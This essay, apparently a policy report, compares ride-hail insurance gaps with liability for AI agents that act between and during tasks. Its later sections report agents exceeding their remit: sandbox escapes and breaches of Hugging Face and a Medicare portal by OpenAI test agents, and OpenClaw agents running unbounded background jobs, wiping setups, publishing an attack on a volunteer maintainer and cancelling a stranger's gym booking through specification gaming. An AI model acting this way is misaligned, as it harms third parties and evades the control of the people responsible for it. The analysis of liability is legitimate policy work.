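The model spread quickly. By July 2015, 27 states and the District of Columbia had set insurance requirements for ride-hail companies, according to the National Academies. Bills had failed to advance in 14 states, including New York and Oregon. A national body of state legislators later adopted its own model act based on the compromise. By October 2023, NAIC's *Commercial Ride-Sharing* counted at least 51 states and territories with ride-hail insurance laws, many based on the same framework.

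### What an injured person could collect

Suppose a ride-hail driver carelessly hits a pedestrian and causes $400,000 in injuries. Nobody else is hurt, the driver is wholly at fault, and every insurance policy has the lowest limits the law allows.

| Law and period | Insurance pays | Pedestrian still needs |
|---|---|---|
| California's AB 2293, Period 1 | $50,000 primary + $200,000 excess = $250,000 | $150,000 |
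| Model bill, Period 1 | $50,000 primary | $350,000 |
| Either law, Period 2 | $400,000 from the $1 million policy | Nothing |

Period 2 differs from Period 1 only in that the driver has tapped the screen to accept a ride. The car still has no passenger and the pedestrian's injuries are the same, but insurance pays the pedestrian $150,000 more in California and $350,000 more in a state that copied the model bill. To recover that amount in Period 1, the pedestrian has to sue a driver who may own very little, or show that the company is itself liable. The model bill's sentence about control would make the company's liability harder to show.

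These are the 2014 figures. California changed the section again in October 2025, as LegiScan's *CA SB371* (2025) shows.

The Liu family's medical costs were about $500,000 for three people. If AB 2293 had been in force on the night of the crash, the primary policy would have paid at most $100,000 for all their injuries and the excess policy another $200,000. The $300,000 total is ten times what the driver's personal policy offered, but it would have left the family about $200,000 short. The shortfall would have been larger if nearly all the costs belonged to one victim, because the primary policy pays only $50,000 per person. Under the model bill, the family would have received at most $100,000, leaving them at least $400,000 short.

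The July and August drafts of AB 2293 would both have required enough insurance to cover the whole $500,000. The final version would not have fully covered the crash that prompted the bill. Supporters could fairly answer that such accidents are rare. Kelly cites estimates that about 5 per cent of accidents lead to injury claims above $100,000 and 2 per cent to injury costs above $300,000. California's limits would therefore cover most claims, while the model bill's would fall short for more people with serious injuries.

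The National Academies give the usual reason for lower limits in Period 1, which is to match the amount of insurance to the level of for-hire risk. This conflates the likelihood of an accident with the amount of insurance needed when one happens. If drivers have fewer accidents while waiting, an insurer can charge less for that period without reducing what it pays per accident. Having no passenger in the car justifies a lower limit per accident, since fewer people can be hurt, but not a lower limit per person. Consumer groups similarly told the NAIC that an injury or death should not be worth less because of the period in which it occurred.

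The best argument for the lower sum was political. Uber and Lyft would probably have kept fighting a higher one, leaving waiting drivers on contingent coverage for longer. Without accident data, any figure was hard to defend, including the one legislators chose. Colorado's insurance division concluded in January 2015 that 50/100/30 was sufficient until better data justified a change, and AB 2293 required a study by the end of 2017.

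### Insuring the car like a taxi

A legislature could also avoid most of these boundaries by requiring commercial insurance at all times. In 2014, California considered bills by Assembly Member Adrin Nazarian that would have required ride-hail companies to carry insurance like that of taxis or other commercial carriers. An early version of one bill required full-time commercial coverage. The bills died in committee.

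Houston and New York City required ride-hail cars to have the same commercial insurance as taxis and other hired vehicles, according to the National Academies. The companies opposed the rules at first but largely complied, and they were operating in both cities in 2015.

This approach is attractive because one policy covers every use of the car. A driver who has forgotten to log off is still covered. A victim can identify the insurer without the app's records, and the claim reaches the right insurer even if the victim never learns that the driver was working, which the phased laws cannot ensure. Taxi operators and their ride-hail competitors would also have the same insurance costs.

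A flat annual premium is expensive for people who drive only occasionally. At the NAIC's figure of $5,000 to $7,000 a year, someone who drives five hours a week would pay roughly $19 to $27 per hour of work, compared with $3 to $5 for someone who drives 30 hours a week. Many part-time drivers would presumably quit, which would benefit the taxi trade but leave passengers with fewer cars. The National Academies add that a flat premium encourages owners to keep their cars in commercial service as much as possible and makes no use of the app's detailed records, which insurers could use to charge for actual driving.

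California could have required full-time insurance only from full-time drivers, using miles driven or money earned to identify them. Kelly reports that this would have complicated the rules and made more work for insurers and companies. It would also have created a new boundary to dispute, between drivers just below and just above the threshold.

Requiring the same insurance as taxis does not guarantee a large payment either. The National Academies found that local requirements for taxis ranged from $35,000 to $2 million per incident, with no data to justify the spread. Houston's ordinance required $1 million during a ride, but in Period 1 it required commercial insurance only at the Texas minimum, which the NAIC lists as $30,000 for one person's injuries, $60,000 for an accident and $25,000 for property. The pedestrian with $400,000 of injuries would have had an insurer to claim from as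 soon as the Houston driver logged on, but could have collected only $30,000.

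## Has the ride-hail settlement held?

Insurers say the ride-hail laws have achieved their main purpose of preventing disputes over who pays. In April 2026, Bob Passmore of the American Property Casualty Insurance Association told a committee of state legislators that 49 states had adopted laws based on a common model, and that the model had been very successful at preventing such disputes. The committee belongs to the National Council of Insurance Legislators (NCOIL), which turned the 2015 compromise into a model act in July 2015. The minutes (NCOIL, 2026) show that Uber and Lyft came to the same meeting to ask for lower insurance limits.

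How well these laws have held up matters to anyone who wants to copy them for AI agents. The settlement never covered some crashes, and the companies have been trying to narrow what it does cover.

### Crashes that the periods miss

California's law and the model both require primary coverage whenever the driver is logged on. In 2016 the National Academies complained that scaling insurance to for-hire activity ignores the miles a driver covers before a match and after dropping a passenger off, such as on the way to a city centre or an airport to look for fares. The complaint is valid for drivers who log off, but taken literally it is too broad, because it also includes drivers who are logged on.

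Suppose a driver takes a passenger 40 miles to an airport, finds no fare for the return trip and switches off the app to drive home. The driver is on that road only because of the ride, but now counts as a private motorist. If the driver hits someone, the driver's personal insurer should pay, since the car is neither carrying anyone for money nor available for hire. The victim can claim from that insurer, though it may owe only the state minimum.

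Crash victims are worse off when the ride was arranged outside the app. Under NCOIL's *Model Act to Regulate Insurance Requirements for Transportation Network Companies* (2015), a ride begins when a driver accepts a request through the company's network. If a regular passenger texts the driver directly and pays in cash while the app is off, the company's coverage does not apply, but the livery exclusion in the driver's personal policy probably does. This recreates the gap of 2013, when both insurers had good grounds to refuse a claim. It would be hard to make a ride-hail company insure trips it knew nothing about, but the gap can leave a pedestrian without compensation because of an arrangement they also knew nothing about.

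Drivers don't have to mention the app unless asked, so some victims never learn that the driver was working, and their claims go to the driver's personal insurer. The National Academies point out that insurers then count the cost of these claims when they price personal policies.

It is also missing from the ride-hail companies' figures. The missing claims probably come mostly from Periods 1 and 2, when there is no passenger and perhaps nobody but the driver knows that the car was working. Lyft told the legislators in April that Period 2, the drive to the pickup, accounts for roughly 12 per cent of its bodily injury claims, a figure that can include only the crashes Lyft hears about. It used the figure to argue for less insurance in that period.

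### Delivery drivers and the same exclusion

The ride-hail laws define the service as transporting riders, so they did little for people who deliver food or parcels. The National Academies note, however, that livery exclusions apply to carrying goods for hire as well as people. A driver who dropped off a passenger and then delivered a meal could therefore go from $1 million of coverage to none, unless the delivery company had chosen to buy insurance. If the driver left the ride-hail app on during the delivery, the ride-hail company's Period 1 policy might apply, but its insurer could argue that the driver was not really available for a ride.

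As with ride-hail, when the gap starts depends on the wording of the driver's personal policy. It might start when the driver begins waiting for orders, or only once the food is in the car.

NCOIL has a separate model act for delivery network companies, and some states have legislated for them separately from ride-hail. A Tennessee law on delivery drivers' insurance takes effect on 1 January 2027. Rabb (2026), in *Tennessee's Nuanced Law on Delivery Drivers and Insurance Takes Effect Jan. 1*, reports that Grubhub, DoorDash, Uber Eats and similar firms, along with their drivers, will need adequate coverage. By then, Colorado will have required primary coverage for waiting ride-hail drivers for almost twelve years.

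Legislators still disagree about whether the two kinds of work are equally risky. At the April meeting, Passmore argued that drivers hurry to reach passengers because passengers may cancel, whereas customers don't usually cancel late deliveries. Mike Meredith, a Kentucky representative, replied that delivery drivers also have promised arrival times and get bad reviews if they miss them. Passmore agreed that the two were somewhat similar. Even if Passmore is right about the difference, it justifies charging a lower premium for delivery work but doesn't justify leaving a pedestrian without an insurer.

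### California cuts coverage for passengers

California's 2014 law required $1 million of uninsured and underinsured motorist coverage while a passenger was in the car. This coverage pays people in the ride-hail car when another driver causes the crash and has too little insurance or none. Senate Bill 371 (SB 371) cut the requirement to $60,000 per person and $300,000 per accident from 1 January 2026. It did not change the $1 million of liability coverage required for crashes that the ride-hail driver causes.

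Uber made its case in *Reforming Insurance in California, and the Future of Rideshare in the State*. It calculated that government-mandated insurance took about a third of each fare in California and nearly half in Los Angeles County. It objected that the $1 million requirement applied to ride-hail cars but not to taxis, buses or private cars, and argued that such a large sum encouraged lawyers to turn minor accidents into million-dollar lawsuits.

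SB 371 was part of a deal between the companies, the governor, legislative leaders and the service workers' union SEIU California. A companion bill let drivers elect a union to negotiate their pay and benefits. Passengers, who lost the coverage, were to benefit from lower fares.

Uber and Lyft had also hired the consulting firm BRG and given its economists claims data. BRG's *Analysis of the Economic Effects of AB 2293 on California Stakeholders* (2025) concluded that the $1 million mandate cost far more than it was worth. Lawyers were involved in nearly 85 per cent of California's uninsured and underinsured motorist claims, compared with 45 per cent in Illinois, where the required limit was much lower. BRG estimated that halving insurance costs could increase the number of rides by nearly 10 per cent, and expected the extra rides to reduce drunk driving.

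The companies' funding is a reason to read the study carefully, but its numbers can be judged on their own. BRG found that where the available limit was $100,000, 96 per cent of personal car claims settled for less. But a claim can hardly settle for much more than the policy limit, so the figure shows how often people reached the limit, not how much the other 4 per cent needed. It also applies to a $100,000 limit, while California chose $60,000. BRG's summary compares average payouts of more than $300,000 for litigated claims in California with $30,000 per claim in Illinois, which seems to set the most expensive Californian cases against all the Illinois ones. The study does provide decent evidence that $1 million was more than most claimants needed, but that doesn't show that $60,000 is enough.

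Injury lawyers object that even moderate injuries can exceed the new limits. Two of them, writing in Advocate Magazine (2026), give the example of six passengers in a ride-hail vehicle hit by an uninsured driver, each with at least $100,000 of damages. The old coverage could have paid all $600,000. The new coverage pays at most $60,000 per person and $300,000 in total, so an equal split would give each passenger only $50,000. One lawyer may be unable to represent all six, because any money won for one passenger reduces what is left for the others.

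Injury lawyers earn their living from such claims, so they have as clear an interest as Uber, but their advice to colleagues gives some idea of what happens when coverage shrinks. They recommend looking early for anyone else who might pay, including the other driver's employer, the public body responsible for the road and the manufacturer of a defective car. They also expect some cases to be no longer worth litigating fully. SB 371 may therefore lead to fewer expensive lawsuits against ride-hail insurers and move some of the remaining claims to new defendants.

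How much an injured passenger can collect in Period 3 now depends heavily on which driver was careless. A passenger with $400,000 of injuries can still collect the whole amount if the ride-hail driver caused the crash. If an uninsured driver in another car caused it, the ride-hail coverage pays $60,000, and the passenger has to seek the rest from their own insurance or another defendant, if either is available.

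Jesse Bjorkman, an Alaska state senator, told the NCOIL committee about a drunk, uninsured driver who hit an Uber with a passenger in the back seat. The accident happened during the period with the highest liability limit, but the Uber driver had been able to waive uninsured-motorist coverage, so there was "no payer" for the very high medical bills. Brad Nail, representing Uber, explained that the model act follows each state's rules for private cars, so if a motorist may reject this coverage, a ride-hail policy may omit it too.

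### A proposal to pay less on the way to a pickup

The amendments before NCOIL would lower the liability limit itself. NCOIL's *Property & Casualty Insurance Committee Interim Committee Meeting* (2026) records Nail's explanation of them at a video meeting in June. The $1 million requirement would start when the passenger gets in rather than when the driver accepts a ride. Until then, the Period 1 limits would apply, including $50,000 for one person's injuries. Nail's reason was that a car without passengers presents much the same risk whether or not its driver has accepted a ride.

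Lyft reported in April that more than 90 per cent of its bodily injury claims were worth less than $100,000, and over 85 per cent less than $50,000. These figures don't support the change well, because insurers would still pay any claim below $50,000 in full. The direct saving would come from paying less to the minority of people with worse injuries. A pedestrian with $400,000 of injuries, hit by a driver on the way to a pickup, would collect $50,000 instead of the full amount.

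Lyft responds that high limits attract lawsuits and inflate claims of every size. That may well be true, but then the saving depends on how much litigation would fall, and neither company gave the legislators an estimate.

An injured pedestrian's coverage would still jump at a moment unrelated to the injury, but it would do so later in the trip than it does now.

The insurers accepted most of the amendments but opposed this one. Passmore told legislators that insurers sell drivers add-on policies that fit around the companies' coverage, and would have to rewrite them for a risk that nobody had measured separately. When Nail said in June that states including Texas, Florida and Georgia had already adopted the proposed changes, Passmore pointed out that no state had changed the limits. North Dakota had only renamed the periods.

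Matt Lehman, an Indiana representative and former NCOIL president, objected for another reason. He said a waiting driver is in a personal car with a personal policy, and enters a "commercial space" on accepting a ride. He feared that equal limits would blur this difference. But under the model, personal insurers can exclude both periods, so the amendment would not change which insurer pays. Passmore told the same meeting that a typical livery exclusion applies as soon as a driver becomes available on the app. If a former president of the body that wrote the model still thinks of waiting drivers as private motorists, many drivers and victims probably do too.

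Massachusetts has considered moving in the opposite direction. Study questions posted on the Massachusetts Legislature website include whether every ride-hail car should carry $1 million of coverage whenever it is working, and whether better tracking of driving behaviour could help insurers offer more coverage in Period 1. Requiring $1 million throughout would raise the lower limit and so remove the jump in coverage when a driver accepts a ride.

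### Can the victim sue the company?

Required insurance covers the driver's mistakes, but whether the company is also liable is a separate question, as a case against the car-sharing company Zipcar shows. In 2009 a driver rear-ended by a Zipcar sued both the Zipcar's driver and the company. The National Academies recount that a New York court ruled for Zipcar in 2010 under the Graves Amendment, a 2005 federal law that protects car rental companies from vicarious liability for their customers' driving. Zipcar still provided liability insurance for its members, so people they injured could claim on that insurance.

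Ride-hail companies want similar protection. Lyft's representative, Megan Sirjane-Samples, compared the company to Hertz, which is not liable when a renter drives badly. She added that courts deciding whether to end cases without a trial had overwhelmingly found that ride-hail companies were not vicariously liable for drivers. This is Lyft's own summary and leaves out cases that settled, such as the Liu family's. The comparison with Hertz is also weak, because Hertz has little to do with the journey after it hands over the keys. A ride-hail company matches the driver with a passenger and, as Nail told legislators while describing Uber's safety features, can tell where they are at any moment.

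Uber's argument about waste is stronger. Scott Jalowiec, who manages its complex litigation, said Uber faces almost 1,000 lawsuits a year, and the vast majority do not accuse it of doing anything wrong. Some concern drivers who were not on the app at the time, or who only had an Uber sticker on the car. He described spending $100,000 to defend cases that settled for $15,000 from the driver's insurance. If the insurance is enough to pay the victim, suing the company as well achieves little.

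Three of the amendments would make such suits harder. One declares that the app is not a product, which would block claims that a defective design contributed to a crash. Another declares that drivers are independent contractors, not employees or agents, if the company meets four conditions. It must not set their hours, drop them for refusing a particular ride, stop them from using rival apps between rides or bar them from other work. The test concerns the general terms of the relationship, so a driver would have the same status while waiting as with a passenger in the car.

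Under the remaining amendment, a company is not liable merely for operating its network or being affiliated with a driver, "as long as there is no gross negligence" or crime on its part. Gross negligence means extreme carelessness, which is much harder to prove than ordinary negligence. Uber maintained that it would remain fully accountable for its own negligence. Edmond Jordan, a Louisiana representative, pointed out in June that the draft mentioned only gross negligence, and Nail offered to discuss new wording with him privately.

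A lot of money could depend on that word. Suppose a company ignores several complaints about a driver's speeding, and the driver hits a cyclist on the way to a pickup, causing $400,000 of injuries. Under the lower Period 2 limit, insurance would pay $50,000, and the cyclist would have to sue the driver or the company for the other $350,000. Uber's account of the amendment suggests that a claim for carelessly keeping the driver on the app would survive. The company could reply that choosing drivers is part of operating its network, so the cyclist must prove gross negligence. By lowering coverage, the amendments make a claim against the company more important to the victim, but they also make that claim harder to win.

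A driver's car insurance does not normally cover a deliberate assault, so a passenger who is assaulted may depend on the company's own liability. Sarah Collins, an injury lawyer, told the April meeting about a client who reported that an armed Lyft driver had sexually assaulted her during a ride. Collins argued that a taxi company would be fully liable and that the amendments would weaken the incentive to screen drivers. Nail thought the client would still have a claim. Tom Oliverson, a Texas representative, said he was not convinced.

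The committee's chair had expected a vote in Boston in July, but NCOIL (2026) announced that it had readopted the existing model only until its annual meeting in November, while members developed the amendments. This was the fourth short extension in a year. In an August newsletter, NCOIL (2026) still listed the changes as unfinished and warned that "nothing is set in stone". Even if NCOIL adopts the amendments, each state legislature would have to change its own law before injured people in that state had less coverage.

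## Who answers for what an agent does between tasks?

A victim can sue a ride-hail driver who hits them while waiting for a match, but cannot sue an AI agent that causes harm between tasks. Everyone connected with the agent may have been asleep when the harm occurred. In *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, Li, an actuary, gives the usual legal answer that agents are tools "and their actions are attributed to their owners", and considers this beyond serious dispute. That answer settles that the agent itself owes nothing, but leaves open who the owner is. In the furniture importer's case, it could be the importer, the software firm or the laboratory. Eastland (2026), in *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, describes the law as unsettled, with few precedents on who pays for a rogue agent's damage or how careful a developer has to be.

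### How an agent starts work without a request

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes the half-hourly check in OpenClaw, the personal assistant agent. A background program prompts the model to go through a checklist file and deal with anything that needs attention. If nothing does, the model returns a fixed reply, which the program hides from the owner. Otherwise, the agent can answer an email, run a script or message the owner.

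What the agent does when it wakes depends partly on its memory. OpenClaw keeps notes and operating instructions in text files and gives the instructions to the model at every turn. A sentence the owner typed weeks ago can therefore affect tonight's run, and so can one the agent wrote itself, since it can edit all of these files.

Standing permissions determine how much damage a run can do. On a personal computer, OpenClaw can access every local file, stored credential and service by default. Shapira and colleagues instead put their agents on separate virtual machines, which let owners choose what to share. For example, an owner could let an agent read a calendar but not change it. An agent with read-only access to a folder cannot delete its files, whatever the model does between tasks.

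An agent between tasks can be in any of four states. An agent that is switched off cannot act, but switching it off may not stop a program it started earlier or cancel its passwords. An agent that is on but idle does no harm until something wakes it. Once awake, it may act on an old or general instruction from the user or from the software's setup process. Finally, a laboratory may be running the agent for training or testing, with no customer involved.

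### Two weeks with agents left running

*Agents of Chaos* describes two weeks in early 2026 when twenty AI researchers tried to make OpenClaw agents misbehave. The agents had email accounts, a shared chat server, lasting memory and unrestricted access to their machines' command lines. Four ran on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, and two on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The paper reports eleven cases in which something went wrong. Because the researchers were looking for weaknesses, these cases don't show how often such failures occur in ordinary use.

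The agents rarely used their scheduled check-ins to pursue a goal and usually asked a human for detailed instructions, even when told to act independently. Faulty scheduling software may partly explain this, and newer models have since replaced the ones in the study. Still, most of the problems began with someone's request.

The agents were worse at stopping. When someone other than the owner asked one to monitor a file, it started two background programs with no end condition, reported that the setup was complete and moved on. When someone told the same agent and another to reply to each other's messages, they kept going for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, the small chunks of text that models process. That many tokens cost very little, but a similar program that sent emails or placed orders could do real damage long after everyone had forgotten the request.

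In another case, a researcher who did not own the agent asked it to delete an email containing a secret. The agent had no tool for deleting emails, so it wiped its own email setup, but the email remained in the mailbox on the provider's website. Shapira and colleagues ask whether the fault lies with the person who asked, the agent, the owner who set no access controls, the developers of OpenClaw or the model provider. They leave the question open and warn that, for some outcomes, there may be no single human who can reasonably claim responsibility.

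This case seems easier than they suggest. The researcher pressed for the deletion and twice approved the reset after the agent had described it as a "nuclear" option. If a stranger did that to a business, the business would have a good claim against the stranger. The case of the endless background programs is harder, because the person who asked for them wanted something harmless and may never have known they were still running.

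### The agent that attacked a volunteer

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a free Python library for drawing charts. Daring Fireball's *An OpenClaw AI Agent Wrote and Published a Hit Piece* (2026) quotes him on the project's rule that a human who understands the changes must be involved in any new code. In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent calling itself MJ Rathbun submitted what Willison (2026) describes as a minor performance improvement. Shambaugh closed the submission, and the agent published a 1,100-word attack on him.

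The agent's operator later came forward anonymously. Shambaugh reproduces the operator's statement in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, his account on The Shamblog. The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software, to blog often about its work, and to create scheduled reminders "for almost everything" and manage them itself. When the agent reported comments on its code, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication.

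Somebody had given the agent a general instruction to write blog posts about its coding, and a rejected contribution was part of that. Nobody had asked for this particular post, but under the definitions used here, the agent was probably still carrying out a task. An operator could argue otherwise, much as Uber argued that a driver looking for a fare was not yet providing a service.

The file that set the agent's personality included the instruction "Don't stand down" and described the agent as a "scientific programming God". The agent could edit the file, and the operator didn't know when that instruction had appeared. Shambaugh thinks the operator may have written the file much as published, or the agent may have gradually rewritten it. He puts the chance that the agent wrote the attack without direction at 75 per cent, that the operator directed or approved it at 20 per cent, and that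 a human was pretending to be an AI at 5 per cent.

If the operator directed the attack, it is an ordinary case of a person using software to harm someone. If not, the question is whether the operator was careless. The operator had given the agent a public platform and told it not to ask before replying to people, which looks careless even if nobody could have predicted this post. California's AB 316 already prevents defendants from using an AI's autonomy as a defence in itself.

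### Agents that a laboratory runs for itself

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) explains that it was testing how well several models, including one it never intended to release, could carry out cyberattacks. It had reduced their tendency to refuse such work and switched off other safeguards. The models found a way out of the test environment and onto the internet, then entered Hugging Face's systems to get the answers to the test.

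Hugging Face detected the intrusion and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, later said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. Malicious intent matters for a criminal complaint but not for a negligence claim, which only requires carelessness.

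Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) provides the best evidence of carelessness. A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June, and staff traced it to agents moving through the network. The staff on call decided that the test did not need to stop. Even if a test of hacking ability is bound to set off alarms, as OpenAI could reply, its staff had already identified the agents as the source, and pausing the test would have done little harm compared with an intrusion into another company.

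In the second breach, on 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent running without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending at someone's request. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) recounts that the agent first failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then broke into a Medicare statistics portal and retrieved public and non-public data. In an email to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed patient records, personal information or passwords.

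OpenAI sent that email on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. It had documented the incident internally by 12 August, during a review of billions of training and evaluation runs. The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, where staff first saw it the next day. *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long' for OpenAI* (Kobie, 2026) reports the prime minister's anger at the delay. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed four more incidents in October and had taken months to discover or disclose the two it rated "critical". Even where the law is clear, such delays can prevent victims from making a claim because they don't know about the breach.

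The responsible company is easy to name in both cases. OpenAI trained the models, put them into service and set their tasks, so it was provider, deployer and user at once. A law that defined a task as work for a customer could still fail to cover either breach, because neither agent had a customer. It would be better to treat the laboratory as the user whenever its own staff or software assigns the work.

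Organisations other than the model's maker sometimes run laboratory-style tests. In August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, told OpenAI that models had gone beyond the permitted scope during one of the institute's own security tests. It identified 19 such events, of which two involved an OpenAI model and the rest involved models from another laboratory. Because the institute had set up the test and given the agents their instructions, it would have been the natural first defendant if an outsider had suffered a loss. A rule that made the model's maker pay for losses from every test would not have applied to the institute.

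### Should the user, the deployer or the provider pay?

A user who leaves an agent on overnight to watch for orders benefits from its work and can switch it off, so they should arguably accept the risk of what else it does. But this argument assumes that the user knows the agent wakes up, and OpenClaw's users may not. Its setup turns on a check every half hour, and the software hides the result when there is nothing to report, so a user could go for weeks without noticing the checks.

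The user may also be impossible to find or may be the victim. The person behind MJ Rathbun came forward anonymously, and Shambaugh did not know their name. In the email case, the agent destroyed its owner's setup at someone else's request, so holding the owner liable would have left the loss with the victim.

The deployer could probably have prevented the harm more easily than the user. It can choose how often the agent wakes, whether it can delete files and when it needs approval, and one change protects every customer. A software firm can also reasonably be expected to know its own defaults, whereas not all users read settings pages closely.

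This argument is hard to apply to MJ Rathbun. OpenClaw is free software that its creator handed to an open-source foundation, as Li notes, so there may be no business selling the agent. The operator configured the agent and put it into service, and so was both deployer and user. The default wake-up interval mattered little because the operator had asked for the agent's schedules. The people who wrote the software could be identified and held responsible, but they did not choose the task or the personality file, or decide to publish without review.

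The provider shaped the model's tendencies. If a model tends to delete files it classifies as untidy, the provider can discover this through testing and correct it for every user, while a furniture importer using the model can do neither. This argument for holding the provider responsible is strongest in the Hugging Face case, where OpenAI had weakened the models' refusals.

The case for holding a model's provider responsible is weaker when something other than its model could have caused the behavior. MJ Rathbun's operator switched between models from several companies, so a claim against a provider would first have to show whose model wrote the post. In *Agents of Chaos*, agents built on Claude carried out most of the tasks requested by people other than their owner, and agents built on Kimi had similar trouble telling whom to obey. Two laboratories had trained the models separately, but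 all the agents used OpenClaw with few restrictions. This suggests that the software and its permissions were part of the cause, although the study did not compare different setups closely enough to be sure.

On these arguments, responsibility should start with whoever decided when the agent would wake up and what it was allowed to do. That will often be the deployer, but a user who takes over those choices should also take on much of the responsibility. A provider should be held responsible when it ran the agent itself, or when it knew of a dangerous tendency and failed to correct it or warn people.

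### Which older legal ideas fit?

Employers can be liable for careless supervision, for instance if they know that a delivery driver drinks and keep giving him the van. Courts usually require that the employee also committed a wrong, such as driving negligently. That requirement fits AI agents poorly because an agent cannot commit a legal wrong. The law also expects people to take care with things and animals under their control, and this duty fits agents much better. If someone leaves a gate open and their dog runs into the road, nobody has to prove that the dog was at fault.

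People use agents so that they don't have to watch them, so a duty to supervise has to apply mainly to decisions the owner makes beforehand, such as which actions need approval, and to what the owner does after a warning. MJ Rathbun's operator left the agent running for six days after the attack. That seems careless, but Shambaugh reports no further attacks, so a claim based on those six days could cover only the harm from leaving the post online. A claim for the original attack has to rest on the earlier decision to let the agent publish without review.

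Yao discusses the view that courts could ask whether the general kind of failure was foreseeable, even if the particular one was not. Yao accepts that this test helps to establish a duty of care but points out that it does not show how to divide fault among several parties. An operator, a software firm and a laboratory could all have foreseen that an unsupervised agent might publish something harmful.

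Careless entrustment means giving something dangerous to a person who is likely to misuse it. The standard example is lending a car to a drunk friend. This fits a software firm that gives a powerful agent to a customer it knows to be reckless, because the customer is a human who can do wrong. It fits less well when the user entrusts a folder to the agent, since the usual claim depends on the borrower's carelessness. A broader version has some support, because an adult who hands a loaded gun to a small child can be liable even though the child is too young to be at fault. But that claim is really about the adult's carelessness, so the supplier might as well sue the importer for ordinary negligence.

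Vicarious liability depends on whether the act fell within the scope of the work, which can be wider than the instructions. A nightclub may have to pay when its bouncer injures a customer while throwing him out, even if it told the bouncer never to use force. By the same reasoning, a blog post about rejected code might fall within MJ Rathbun's work although nobody wanted an attack. Vicarious liability needs a human wrongdoer, so it does not apply directly to an AI agent, but the scope test can still help a court decide what the operator authorised.

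The exception for a "frolic", or private detour, is riskier to apply to agents. A driver who crashes on a frolic is still liable to the victim, even if the employer is not. Because an agent is not liable for anything, excusing its user could leave the victim with no one to sue. Yao avoids this by pairing the frolic rule with strict liability for the developer of a defective agent. Adopting the frolic rule without that liability would create a gap between tasks much like the one ride-hail drivers faced.

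### The supplier's files at 02:00

Suppose first that the software firm set the schedule that started the importer's agent, which then tidied the shared folder and deleted the supplier's files, causing a loss of $40,000.

The supplier's best claim is against the software firm for negligence. The firm let an agent delete files permanently with no request pending and no human awake to approve it. It could have made the agent ask first, or move unwanted files to a bin for 30 days. Customers often share folders with outsiders, so the firm should have expected some files to belong to other people.

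The importer bears some of the responsibility. A bookkeeping agent needs to read invoices but hardly needs permission to delete a supplier's designs, and the importer granted that permission and left it in place. The importer is more responsible if the firm offered read-only access and made clear that the agent would run at night. The case against the laboratory is weaker unless it knew that its model tended to delete files unprompted.

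The supplier also faces two problems. Negligence law generally compensates damaged property more readily than lost money, and it is not always clear which one a deleted file counts as. The supplier may have kept its only copy in a folder that others could edit, which a court could treat as carelessness.

If the importer set the schedule, who is responsible depends on what it asked the agent to do. If it had written "tidy the shared folder every night at 2", the run would be a task, and the importer would have asked for changes to a folder containing other people's work. If it had scheduled the agent only to match invoices, and the agent also tidied the folder, the importer would have chosen when the agent ran without asking it to delete anything.

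Many courts can divide a loss according to fault. The shares below are guesses, based on the assumption that the supplier kept no backup and the laboratory knew of no problem.

| What started the 02:00 run | Software firm pays | Importer pays | Supplier bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm's default schedule, with no request | $28,000 (70%) | $8,000 (20%) | $4,000 (10%) |
| The importer's instruction to tidy the folder | $12,000 (30%) | $24,000 (60%) | $4,000 (10%) |
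| The importer's instruction to match invoices | $24,000 (60%) | $12,000 (30%) | $4,000 (10%) |

The firm keeps a share of the responsibility even when the importer asked for the tidying, because the firm allowed permanent deletion without approval. In a fourth case, the firm supplies the nightly check switched off, and the importer turns it on without requesting any particular work. The agent would still be between tasks, but the importer would have chosen to let it run, so the importer's share should be larger than if the firm had switched the check on by default.

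The supplier loses $40,000 in every version. It cannot see the agent's settings, so it may have to sue both companies to find out which one set the schedule.

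## Who answers for what an agent does during a task?

When an agent causes harm during a task, a court can compare what the agent did with what it was asked to do. The agent may have followed its user's instructions exactly, pursued the user's goal by a means nobody chose, or done something unrelated to the request.

If a user tells an agent to send insulting emails to a rival's customers and it sends them, the user is responsible much as if they had typed the emails themselves. IMDA's working group thought that courts could "look through" an agent to the person whose instructions it followed. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, seems to think many incidents are like this. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) reports a September talk in which Ferguson discussed companies that had claimed an AI system escaped human control. According to Ferguson,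 audit trails later showed the systems doing what people had told them to. Two incidents from earlier in the year are harder to explain that way.

### A gym class and a deleted database

Andrew, an Australian who works for a company that sells AI products, asked an OpenClaw agent running on Anthropic's Claude to book him into a popular morning gym class. The agent found a flaw in the booking software and reserved classes months earlier than the gym allowed (Sharma, 2026, *AI agent hacks gym booking system while trying to get its user a spot*). Andrew also asked it to move him up a waitlist. The agent found that customers could cancel each other's reservations and used this to remove a stranger from the list, according to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026). Andrew asked the agent to put the person back, but it could not, according to Information Age's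 *AI agent hacks gym to book workout*.

The Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber security agency, published a warning the day after the story broke. ASD (2026) linked the incident to "specification gaming", in which an agent finds a shortcut that technically achieves an objective but conflicts with what the user meant.

Andrew never asked the agent to remove anyone, though his request came close, because people move up a waitlist only when somebody ahead of them leaves or drops back. Still, someone who asked a receptionist for the same favour would not expect the receptionist to cross out another customer's name. A court would also want to know whether Andrew had already noticed the early bookings. If he had, he gave the agent another request knowing that it would break the gym's rules to get him a place.

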